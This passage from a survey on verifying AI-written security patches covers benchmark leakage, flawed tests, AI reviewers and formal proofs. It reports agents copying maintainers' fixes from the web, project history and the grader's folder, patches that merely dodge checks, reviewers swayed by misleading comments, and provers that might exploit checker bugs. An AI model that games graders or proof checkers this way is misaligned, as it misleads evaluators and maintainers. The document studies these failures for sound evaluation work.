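Comparing the patched program with the old one is a better way to detect damage to ordinary features. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) does this with inputs that reach the changed code without crashing the old version. A good patch should leave the results for these inputs unchanged. But this comparison would probably find nothing for `range()` either, because the AI patch changes the result only for calls that used to take the wrong route. Those calls crashed the old program, so there is no old result to compare.

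Comparing a patch with a correct repair would expose the difference. When Shen and colleagues left out this comparison, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. They read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that every one was wrong. But maintainers repairing a new flaw have no correct version to compare with.

Even with a perfect rule, fuzzing covers only the inputs it tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs. A flaw may remain reachable by a path that none of the tested inputs takes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that two patches can therefore pass the same checks even though only one repairs the root cause. Expert reviewers can usually tell the two apart, but there are too few reviewers for the current backlog.

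### When the model can look up the answer

Most of these evaluations use old bugs that already have a correct fix, which a model may be able to find. Researchers call this leakage. It is a worse problem than a weak test, because a copied fix will pass even the developer's test.

Le and colleagues saw it happen in several ways. In one case, Claude Code had web access. After reading the bug report, it spent its next four steps fetching pages, including the maintainers' fix, and then wrote a patch that followed it. In another, the researchers had deliberately left the project's full change history in the working folder. The bug report mentioned an earlier bug of the same kind, so the agent looked up how the developers had fixed that one, as any sensible developer would, and found the code it needed. In a third, the agent could open the automatic grader's folder, which contained the maintainers'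 patch.

The project history has distorted results in well-known benchmarks for ordinary bugs:

- In SWE-Bench Pro, removing the later history lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6%, and that of GPT-5.4 by 3.3 percentage points, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). When the researchers told two smaller models to inspect the history, their scores rose by 17 and 21 points.
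- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that blocking leaks in the same benchmark turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and changed only 15 results the other way.
- *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models diagnose faults in systems spread over several machines, originally had folder names that contained the number of the bug report. Agents searched the history for that number. Removing the later changes cut the attempts by GPT-5.4 that the researchers flagged for this from 102 out of 360 to four.

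A model can also have learned the fix in training, and changing the test environment cannot prevent that. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of the ten leading systems on two benchmarks after leaving out contaminated bugs. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on one benchmark and up to 55.9% on the other, with generally larger drops for harder bugs.

It is hard to tell from a patch alone whether an agent remembered the human fix or looked it up. Shen and colleagues suggested that agents working in the full project copied more human fixes than models that saw only the faulty code because the extra context helped them remember. But they used SEC-bench, a set of 300 older flaws and one of six collections in which Le and colleagues found the complete project history still in place, so some of the agents may have read the fix there.

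It is fine for a model to look up a fix in real work. A maintainer backporting a patch wants the model to start from the upstream change. The high scores mislead only someone with a new flaw, which has no existing fix to look up.

### When a correct patch fails

Mistakes in testing can also make a patch look worse than it is. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the root cause of a flaw and, as instructed, updated the project's tests. The maintainers' own fix had changed the same test file. Their test conflicted with the agent's changes when the grader tried to insert it, and the grader recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run of the Northwestern study's 112 bugs. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' test.

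Slow software can have the same effect. Some of their runs took far longer than expected because Claude Code tried to have a second model check whether each command was safe, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model. Every command was delayed by about two minutes. Because each run has a time limit, the agent could run out of time on a large project and appear unable to repair the bug.

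Errors sometimes occur after the tests have finished, when a program reads the results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit of SWE-bench in which correcting that program alone changed the verdict on 64 patches in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another, though the two versions overlap.

A test can also be too narrow. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* reports that the trial's first scores were too low because five of its security tests rejected valid alternative fixes.

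### The limits of a developer's test

A developer's test can be wrong in the same way, because it records one acceptable result where there may be several. One of the tests in Yu and colleagues' collection checks that Python reports a particular type of error when a function receives an unsuitable value. A patch that reported another type of error could be equally secure and still fail. PHP's test for `range()` is better justified because PHP's documentation supports the expected answer, but many projects have no such documentation.

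Developers also often create a test's expected output by running the PoC on the repaired program and recording the result, and several projects have scripts for this. If the repair is wrong, the expected output will be wrong too, and a better patch will fail the test.

A patch can pass the developer's test and still be poor. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that passed and judged about three quarters equivalent to the developers' fixes. But 10% only got around a check, for example by reserving far more memory than the program needed or by deleting a line that stops the program when something has gone wrong.

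So the 60.7% for Opus 4.7 could be too low, because the tests reject some valid alternative fixes, or too high, because some poor patches pass. Le and colleagues treat a pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality, and Yu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, but it isn't reliably either. If a tenth of the passing patches in the Northwestern study were also bad, the true figure would be about 55% before adding back the valid fixes that the tests rejected, which nobody has counted.

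A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to write the test. Le and colleagues left out bugs whose fixes came without one, so their sample probably favours well-run projects. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) suggests how many fixes this excludes. Of 634 cases in which developers had carried a security fix into another version, only 179 (28%) had an original or backported fix that touched a test file. The researchers kept 45 after also requiring a working build, a PoC and a test that would run.

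A new flaw has no developer's test until someone works out the correct behaviour. The crash report for GH-13094 shows that `range(9.9, '0')` should not crash. A maintainer who writes the test also has to know that PHP should return ten numbers rather than an error, and needs time to write the test before accepting a patch. A model can draft both the patch and the test, but if its patch wrongly makes PHP reject the call, its test will probably check for that error.

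## Can AI systems check each other's fixes?

When the same model writes a patch and its test, the test can repeat the patch's mistake, so an obvious safeguard is to have a different model check the patch. In the published trials, AI reviewers caught many bad patches but missed too many for their approval alone to justify releasing a fix.

### Five kinds of AI checker

Suppose an AI-written patch for the photo library rejects captions longer than 256 bytes, when the correct limit is 255. A model could check the patch in several ways.

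| Kind of check | In the photo library | What the maintainer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the patch | It may notice that the limit is one too high | An opinion with reasons |
| A second model reviews the first one's work | Another company's model reads the same patch | A second opinion |
| A model writes new tests | It writes a photo with a Japanese caption and the expected result | A test that anyone can run again |
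| A model tries to trigger the flaw again | It tries captions of 256 and 301 bytes, and a long photographer's name | A new crash, or a list of failed attempts |
| A tool compares the program before and after the patch | It opens ordinary photos with both versions | An input on which the two versions differ, if it finds one |

The first two methods never run the program, so they need a standard for judging what the model reads. Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) used a marking guide in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, because people agree more when they judge by the same guide. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model drafts a guide for each bug from the bug's description and the correct patch, two experts revise the draft, and a separate model judges every candidate patch against the guide. This saves work when there are many patches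 for one bug, as in a benchmark. But the guide depends on a correct patch, which a maintainer with a new flaw doesn't have.

Tests written by a model can be good evidence that a fix works if somebody checks the tests too. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 353 small software projects, plant flaws in them, and write the attacks and ordinary tests used to grade repairs. The attacks had to work on the flawed version and fail on a reference repair. Experts later examined 100 repairs that had passed all the tests and judged eight incomplete. That is a low miss rate, but the agents knew which routes to attack because they had planted the flaws. A model testing a patch for a new flaw would have to find those routes without that knowledge.

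### How DeepDiff compares two versions of a program

A model that writes a test normally has to supply the right answer. DeepDiff, the tool by Sarker and Lahiri, takes the answer from the old program instead, so the model only has to choose a revealing input. This assumes that the old program behaved correctly whenever it didn't crash.

Their example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. One routine converts a name into a number and uses the number as a position in a table, without checking that the table is long enough. The developers added the missing check. A bad patch also adds a check, but it misreads the signal that the conversion succeeded, so it refuses every valid name. This patch stops the attack and passes the project's tests, but the feature no longer works. Testing both versions with an ordinary name reveals the damage, because the old version creates a file and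 the patched version refuses.

DeepDiff looks for such inputs in five steps:

1. A model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the old and patched code without running either. It traces the routes through the changed code that did not crash before and looks for any on which the two versions would behave differently.
2. For each suspected difference, the model records what kind of input would show it, the path that input takes through each version, and the visible effect. Sarker and Lahiri noticed that the model invented differences much more often when they did not insist on this format.
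3. Another AI agent turns each description into an actual input.
4. DeepDiff runs the old program on the input and discards the input if the program crashes.
5. DeepDiff runs both versions on the remaining inputs and compares the values that the affected function stores in memory. It ignores differences in memory addresses and in the order of the same writes. Any other difference marks the patch as suspect.

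To test the tool, the researchers took 118 memory flaws from 40 open-source C and C++ projects and automatically spoiled the developers' fixes, for instance by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. They dropped 245 of the 496 spoiled patches because these no longer stopped the original attack, which an ordinary test would catch. That left 251 bad patches for the tool to distinguish from 134 good ones.

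| Method | Bad patches caught | Good patches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run new inputs and look only for crashes or a failed build | 6% | Not given |
| Compare versions, with inputs made by altering the PoC | 10% | 6% |
| Compare versions, with inputs that a model wrote after seeing the flaw and the code | 46% | 16% |
| Compare versions, with inputs from the five steps above | 64% | 18% |
| The same, but only if the model also described a visible effect | 62% | 13% |
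| A model reads the code and runs nothing | 79% | 19% |
| The same, but only if the model described at least 12 differences | 16% | 0% |

The rise from 10% to 46% and then 64% is good evidence that models can write useful test inputs. Altering the PoC at random seldom exposes a change in ordinary behaviour, while a model can target the lines that changed. Comparing the two versions on the same inputs matters just as much, since it caught 64% of the bad patches, while looking only for crashes caught 6%.

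Many of the false alarms come from developers changing behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC flaw, the program released memory when a status code was zero and then kept using it. The developers' fix also made the program stop with an error when the code was negative, where it used to carry on. DeepDiff flagged the fix over this difference, which was real but intended. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to weaknesses in how DeepDiff compares the two versions. For the rest, somebody has to decide whether the change is acceptable, which is much easier with an input that triggers it.

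These catch rates may not carry over to the patches that models actually write. A reversed condition is fairly easy to spot by reading, but models more often repair only the symptom or miss a second route to the flaw. DeepDiff tests whether a patch that stops the known attack has damaged anything else. It does not look for other routes, so a maintainer would still need another check that the flaw is fully fixed.

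### How well models judged AI-written patches

In the 1Password study of six difficult flaws, Mierczuk and colleagues used AI to review 6,080 real AI patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it first, in a fresh session with a separate prompt, and then the other model graded it. The researchers averaged the two grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. They also flagged disagreements between the models for people to review.

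The grades matched the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time, a figure flyingpenguin criticised. That is not much better than always choosing the most common of the five grades, which would probably have matched about half the time. Grading with models also means that any weakness the two models share directly affects the results.

The reference answer for Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, contained the maintainers' off-by-one error. The AI graders missed this error in about nine in ten of the AI patches that repeated it, whichever model had written them. Adding a second grader or averaging the grades barely helped. Sending disagreements to people doesn't help when both models agree on the wrong answer.

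Luo and colleagues had the model GPT-5.6-Luna rate one repair for each of their 353 projects on a scale of 0 to 100, twice, in separate sessions. The model saw the reference repair and the test results. The two ratings were within 20 points for 312 repairs (88.4%). The model was fairly consistent, but it could be consistently wrong, and the paper does not report how often the ratings that agreed were right. GPT-5.6-Luna had also powered the agents that built the projects and their reference repairs, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

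The other 41 repairs went to a security expert, who judged 29 of them incomplete. A repair picked at random would probably be incomplete about as often, because even the best AI system in the trial fully repaired only 28% of the projects. The result therefore doesn't show that disagreement is a good warning sign.

The best figure for how many bugs AI reviewers catch after people have missed them is second-hand. *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, describes a test of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for kernel patches. Sashiko's developers ran it on patches that maintainers had merged and later had to correct, and it caught about half of the bugs. That is a real gain, since human reviewers had missed all of them. The comment gives no false alarm rate, and the test covered bugs of every kind, not just security flaws.

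False alarms can be a serious burden in daily use. 1Password runs its own AI reviewer, SAGE, on changes to its code, and its security staff mark the findings thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the reactions were thumbs-down. People may be more likely to react to a finding that annoys them, so the true share of bad findings could be lower. The company has since added a stage that investigates the surrounding code to filter out false alarms.

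### Why two models can make the same mistake

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, planned an experiment to find out how much of AI models' success at repair comes from memorising published fixes. It would repeat earlier studies of AI repair, but move the marker for the faulty line by two, four or eight lines. A model that reasons from the marked line should do worse when the marker is wrong, whereas a model that has memorised the published fix should do about as well. A second model would judge each patch before any tests ran, and people would inspect a sample of the patches that passed. If memorisation explains much of the success, the second model may approve a patch because it recognises the fix.

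The paper is a plan without results, though it includes one trial with GPT-3.5, an old model. The model received a marker pointing at a line containing only a curly bracket and still produced the developers' fix. The researchers take this as a hint of memorisation, but the function was nine lines long, so the model could also have ignored the marker and found the fault itself.

Information that accompanies code can also mislead AI reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several studies of this. In one, all eight models tested were swayed by framing, such as a note that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe. The framing mostly changed how readily the models reported a flaw, not how well they told good code from bad. In another, misleading descriptions of code changes caused AI reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. However, a smaller test of 100 samples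 found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

This is a practical problem when one model checks another's patch, because the patch usually comes with the first model's explanation of the flaw. If that explanation is wrong, the reviewer may well accept it and approve a patch that fixes the wrong thing. One of the studies found that withholding unverifiable comments from the reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them. So it is probably best to show the reviewer the code and the crash but not the first model's explanation.

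An official fix can mislead a reviewer as well. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) found four defective official patches, one of which did not block the known attack. In Apache InLong, a data-transfer system, some AI patches for a flaw disclosed in 2023 also protected a related route that the maintainers had left open for more than three years. A reviewer that treated the official fix as complete might have marked the extra protection as unnecessary. The case also shows that models can find problems that maintainers miss, which is the best reason to use them as reviewers.

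### Running the code or trusting the reader

Anthropic advised 1Password to base verification on running the code, with experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities". Running the code means nobody has to trust the model. If a reviewer claims that a patch refuses valid names, the maintainer can check by trying one.

DeepDiff ran 2,898 usable inputs based on the model's suspected differences, and 1,876 of them (65%) made the two versions behave differently. The suspected differences behind the other third sounded just as plausible. Some may have been real differences that DeepDiff missed because it monitors only the affected function, but a maintainer with only the model's written opinions could not have told which were real. Even when a model's verdict is correct, its reasons may be invented, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*.

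As with fuzzing, though, running the program can reveal damage but can't rule it out. Ruling it out requires a machine-checked proof, which a model can also write.

There is still a reasonable case for letting strong models check alone. In Sarker and Lahiri's test, the model that only read the code caught 79% of bad patches, compared with 64% for the full procedure, and had almost the same share of false alarms. Reading is also far easier to set up, since running a program requires a working build and a way to feed it inputs, and a distributor like Debian would need those for every old version. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so newer ones would probably do better. Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches for ordinary bugs, and all five agreed on only 62.4% of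 them.

A small project with no security expert may have no other reviewer than an AI, and even a fallible review is better than none. But the 79% comes from errors that a program planted, and the AI graders did much worse on real patches for difficult flaws. Until somebody repeats the reading test on patches that models wrote, Anthropic's advice seems right for any flaw that matters.

### What an AI reviewer saves

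Suppose a maintainer has 100 AI patches that stop the known attack, and 33 of them are bad, as in the Northwestern study's results for Claude Opus 4.7. If an AI reviewer catches 79% of the bad patches and wrongly flags 19% of the good ones, it passes 54 good patches and 7 bad ones. About 11% of the patches that reach the maintainer are then bad, down from 33% without the reviewer.

The reviewer also throws out 13 good patches. To end up with as many good ones as before, the maintainer needs about 123 drafts instead of 100, of which about 76 get past the reviewer. So 123 AI reviews save 24 human ones, which is worthwhile if an AI review costs less than about a fifth of a human review. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Using ML filters to help automated vulnerability repairs*, give the general rule, which they worked out for a filter placed before slow tests:

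t ≤ T × (R / P) × (P − g)

Here t is the time the filter takes per patch, T is the time the slower check takes, R is the share of good patches that the filter passes, P is the share of passed patches that are good, and g is the share of drafts that are good. In the example, R is 0.81, P is 0.89 and g is 0.67. If P is no higher than g, the filter is useless, however fast it is.

Under this rule, an AI reviewer that doesn't improve becomes less useful as the models writing patches get better. If 95 of every 100 drafts were good and the reviewer stayed the same, about four in five of the patches it rejected would be good, so an AI review would have to cost less than about 3% of a human one to be worth it.

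All of this depends on knowing the reviewer's error rate, and a rate measured on one kind of patch may not hold for another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a retest of nine automatic checkers on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool, only 83 of which were correct. The checkers that judged patches by similarity to known patches or by learned patterns performed worse, and some that ran the code rejected correct patches when the changes were complex.

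A project can measure its own reviewer as Sashiko's developers did, by running it on old fixes that later needed correcting, and on some that didn't, to count false alarms. 1Password also records the comments its staff leave on lines that SAGE did not flag, as a sign of what it missed. This count leaves out mistakes that both the staff and SAGE overlook.

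## What can a mathematical proof guarantee about a fix?

A proof can guarantee that a patched program obeys a written rule on every input the rule covers, including inputs that no tester or AI reviewer tried. For the photo library, the rule could be that no photo makes the library write outside the memory it has reserved. One proof would cover the 300-byte caption, the 301-byte caption and the 256-byte caption that the maintainer's patch overlooked.

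The proof guarantees only that the code obeys the rule, and a library that ignored every caption would obey it too. A proof also relies on assumptions that can be wrong, such as how the processor behaves. Proofs about software used to be too expensive for nearly every project. AI models now write them in large numbers, so more maintainers will have to judge how much a proof guarantees.

### A rule, a proof and a checker

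Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Somebody then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks the proof. Consider a function that reads one byte from a list of `n` bytes, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
read(list, n, i):
    if 0 ≤ i < n, return the byte at position i
    otherwise, return -1
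```

The specification might be that if the list contains `n` bytes, the function never reads memory outside it, whatever the value of `i`. The proof has two cases. If `i` is at least 0 and less than `n`, the function reads position `i`, which is inside the list. For any other `i`, it reads nothing. Every whole number falls into one of these cases, so the function always meets the specification. If `i` is a 32-bit number, testing every value would take more than four billion runs for a single list.

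A function that always returned −1 would satisfy the specification used in this proof, because the specification doesn't require the function to return the right byte. The proof also assumes that the list really contains the stated number of bytes. If another part of the program passes in a 256-byte list and gives its length as 300, the function can read past the end, and the proof will still be valid. The photo library makes much the same mistake. To rule out this error, somebody has to prove that every part of the program that calls the function gives it the true length.

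Proofs about real programs are too long to check by eye. People and AI models write them for a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which contains a small program, the kernel, that confirms each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses for AI models, because if a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Maintainers can therefore rely on a checked proof without reading it, even if the model that wrote it often makes mistakes.

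### What "verified" can mean

People call software "verified" when somebody has proved any of several claims about it, and some of these are much stronger than others.

| Claim | For the photo library | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | No photo makes the library read or write outside its memory | Captions could come out garbled or not at all |
| No flaw of a named kind | No photo makes the library run text from the file as a command | Every other kind of flaw |
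| Correct behaviour | For every photo, the library returns exactly the caption that the file format prescribes | Anything that the specification gets wrong or leaves out, such as speed |

The rule against memory errors is nearly the same for every program, so stating it takes little thought about the particular program. A specification of correct behaviour, however, has to describe what the program should do with every possible input.

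A proof about a fix can catch only mistakes that violate the claim being proved. PyYAML's developers needed to ensure that no file read with `full_load` could run a stranger's code. Their first repair, the blacklist, did not ensure this, so nobody could have proved that it did, and an attempt would probably have exposed the gap. A proof that PHP never crashes would not have caught the bad AI patch for `range()`, because that patch replaced a crash with an orderly error. Ruling out the patch would have required a proof that `range()` meets a specification of its correct results.

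Describing all of a large program's behaviour is a lot of work for one patch. A narrower rule would require the new version to give the same result as the old one on every input that did not trigger the flaw. DeepDiff tests roughly this on sample inputs, whereas a proof would cover every input the rule applies to. But the proof would fail whenever developers had changed some behaviour on purpose, as they did in OpenSC. The rule would also preserve any bugs in the old version that nobody had noticed.

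Stronger claims are harder to prove. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) used an AI-assisted tool called Accord to prove memory safety for 259 C functions, some of them from industrial cryptographic software. They proved correct behaviour only for red-black trees, which keep data sorted, and for ML-DSA, a digital signature method.

### Proofs that stop at a set size

Some proofs are bounded, meaning they hold only for inputs up to a set size. Loops are a common reason. To prove something about a loop that may run any number of times, the prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every round. For the routine that copies a caption, the invariant might be that the number of bytes copied so far never exceeds the reserved space. Finding invariants takes skill. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language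 with built-in verification, counts them among the annotations that require logic most software developers have never encountered.

If the input can't be longer than 1,000 bytes, a loop that handles one byte at a time runs at most 1,000 times, and a tool can check every iteration without an invariant. The result still covers every input up to the limit, which is far more than anyone could test. A one-kilobyte file has 256 to the power of 1,024 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

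A proof for all files under 64 MB also covers small files that contain very large numbers, such as a tiny photo whose caption length is recorded as four billion bytes. It doesn't cover flaws that only a very large file can trigger, such as a counter that returns to zero after the program has read four billion bytes. This gap matters little for a photo library, but it could be serious for a program that handles backups or video.

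### Proofs before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). It has the strongest kind of proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

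The other standard example is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. According to Dafny's article, CompCert's proofs are eight times the length of the compiler. Few organisations could pay for work like this, and a volunteer with a photo library couldn't.

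### Anthropic and Theorem's 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), which also describes the method:

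1. The team began with existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes data to the library.
2. The team turned the expected outcome of each test into a specification of the compiled program. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that developers put in the code to stop the program when something is wrong).
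3. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program meets the specification.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

The people who wrote the fuzz tests had therefore already decided most of what to prove, and Anthropic's team translated it into a form Rocq could use. With this clever choice, the team got usable specifications for 123 libraries without having to work out what each library is for. But fuzz tests mostly look for crashes, so the proofs cover little about whether the libraries give correct answers. The project included 239 entry points, about two per library, and the proofs don't cover any function that the tests never reach.

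Some libraries did not meet the specification at first. Claude found bugs in them, including some that had gone undetected for years, and fixed them before proving that the corrected versions met the specification. Because the libraries came from a service that fuzzes them, this is good evidence that attempting a proof can reveal flaws that fuzzing misses.

For the patched libraries, the proof was also a much better check on the fix than rerunning the PoC, because it ruled out every route from the entry point to a crash, not just the one Claude had found. Outsiders will want to examine these cases most closely, but they may not be able to yet. EconoTimes reports that the published material includes proofs for programs that needed no changes and specifications for programs Claude couldn't prove, but it doesn't mention proofs for the patched ones. Publishing those might reveal flaws that the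 maintainers had not yet repaired.

The proofs also describe the programs in an unusual setting. Each program is single-threaded (it does one thing at a time), runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and has all its library code built in. The proofs also assume that Linux behaves as it does in the team's model. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different C library, glibc, which supplies basic functions such as copying text. A mistake in the source code would probably show up in both settings, but a mistake by the compiler or in glibc might affect only the version that people use.

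Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why the more common setting is harder. A simple C program on x86 with glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own code. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps on x86, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps on RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have nevertheless published a proof covering complete runs of such a program. The proof assumes the exact processor of their test machine and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash before its own code begins.

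### Signal and other AI-assisted proofs

In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind proved more about a smaller target, using AI agents to verify parts of libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. One agent writes specifications in Lean with guidance from a person. Other agents search for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

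The proofs cover secrecy as well as crashes. They include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified code, compiled for ARM processors. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that they leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example). The agents found no new flaws in the parts they covered.

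*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes work on liblzma, a widely used compression library. AI agents wrote the proofs and suggested refinements, while people wrote and reviewed the specifications and approved any change to their meaning. One 338-line function needed 183,268 lines of proof, more than 500 per line of source code.

| Project | What the proofs show | Lines of proof | Who settled the specification |
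|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Correct behaviour | 200,000 | Experts, over several years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crash or memory error at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | Anthropic's team, from existing fuzz tests |
| AlphaProof Code | Named security properties of Signal's one-to-one messaging | 6.5 million | An AI agent guided by people, who approved the result |
| liblzma decoders | No memory errors, and part of correct behaviour | 183,268 for the largest function alone | People, with suggestions from AI |

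The line counts are rough. The figure of 180 million comes from *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion for the same project. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million" lines, while the technical report gives 6.5 million. These differences matter little because nobody has to read the proofs.

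Another approach is to write new code and its proof together instead of verifying old code. AI models wrote all of Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library in low-level code for six processor families. Its developers specify each cryptographic algorithm in Lean and prove that the code matches the specification. They also prove that the running time doesn't depend on secret data, which rules out one of the side channels that the Signal work doesn't cover. Cryptography suits this approach because published standards already define what the code should compute.

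### How verified software has failed

Verified programs can still have bugs, and Keles notes that both CompCert and seL4 have had them. The cause is usually an error in the specification, in unverified code nearby, or in the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted, such as the description of the processor and the proof checker.

CompCert, a C compiler that is partly proved correct, was a good test of what a proof can guarantee. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares how different compilers handle them. Csmith found more than 300 compiler bugs, most of them in ordinary compilers. The first wrong translations it found in CompCert came from unproved code that processed the source before the verified part began. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer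 extended the proofs to more of that code.

Another CompCert fault was in the trusted base, which the proofs do not cover. The compiler's description of the PowerPC processor put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor cannot carry out. The next tool in the chain caught the mistake. In the part the proofs cover, Csmith found no wrong translations after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler it tested had bugs in the equivalent part.

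*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports the same pattern in three verified systems, each made up of several cooperating computers. The study found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In one system, a crash while the program was saving a snapshot of its data could lose the data. The proof relied on the assumption that saving worked.

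Checking each part also does not prevent an attack on something outside those parts. Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, analysed the theft of $292 million in April 2026 through KelpDAO's bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. It found that every audited component on the blockchain did what its specification required, and that the attackers compromised the operations around those components. Proving the components correct would have given a stronger guarantee than auditing them, but it would not have stopped the theft either.

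A proof's trusted base, the parts readers must accept without proof, can be surprisingly large. The Ethereum Foundation describes a Lean proof for SP1, a system that lets a computer prove that it ran a program correctly. Readers of that proof still have to trust, among other things, the description of the processor, the tools that bring that description and the code into Lean, and the theorem statements themselves. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of the Rust language, where researchers have verified the rules that protect programs from memory errors but not the compiler that enforces them.

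Proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic, DeepMind and Zellic did, removes the compiler from the trusted base. Leip adds that processor instructions are simpler to describe than a programming language, and that one description works for programs in every language. Keles agrees but considers the remaining trusted base huge, because it includes the behaviour of both the processor and Linux.

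An AI model trying to finish a proof might also exploit a bug in the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs, or prove a slightly different theorem from the one requested. Keles writes that people now discuss the possibility of a kernel bug whenever a new Lean proof appears. Axiom, which builds AI provers, uses a Lean tool called comparator to check that its agents have proved the intended theorem. This guards against cheating on a given specification, but a person still has to review the specification itself.

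### Reading the specification instead of the patch

Maintainers don't need to read a patch to check a property that a proof covers, but they still have to check that the specification describes what they want and that the proof's assumptions match the way people run the program. Leip argues that this saves a lot of work, because experts have to examine the checker and the description of the processor only once, and the statement about a particular program is much shorter than its proof.

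For memory errors he is probably right. Once people trust the rule and the tools, a maintainer with a new patch has little more to read. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois goes further and hopes that security may stop depending on the race to patch the next flaw, because developers could prove that flaws are absent. Galois sells verification, and its hope is realistic only for kinds of flaw that somebody has written into a specification. That would still help C libraries a lot, since proving a single claim about memory could prevent thousands of reports like the one about the 300-byte caption.

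It is doubtful that proofs of correct behaviour save reviewers effort. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, three times as many lines as the C code of seL4. Nobody would read all that to approve a fix of a few lines. The effort can be worthwhile only if the same specification serves for many later patches, which is most likely in code that many people use and whose purpose seldom changes. Reading the specification also takes skills that few maintainers have.

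Writing a specification also forces people to settle questions that a patch can leave vague. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, they have to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, and whether a request for memory can fail. Maintainers often haven't decided such things, which is one reason the auditors could not judge many of the AI patches for ordinary bugs.

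It may be impossible to state completely what some software should do. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what the engine should do, but a good seat depends partly on taste. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties that have been proved about it. This is good advice for fixes. An advisory that only calls a patch "verified" is much less useful than one that says a proof rules out memory errors when the library opens any photo under 64 MB, because the second lets users know which errors they can stop worrying about.

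### When AI writes the specification too

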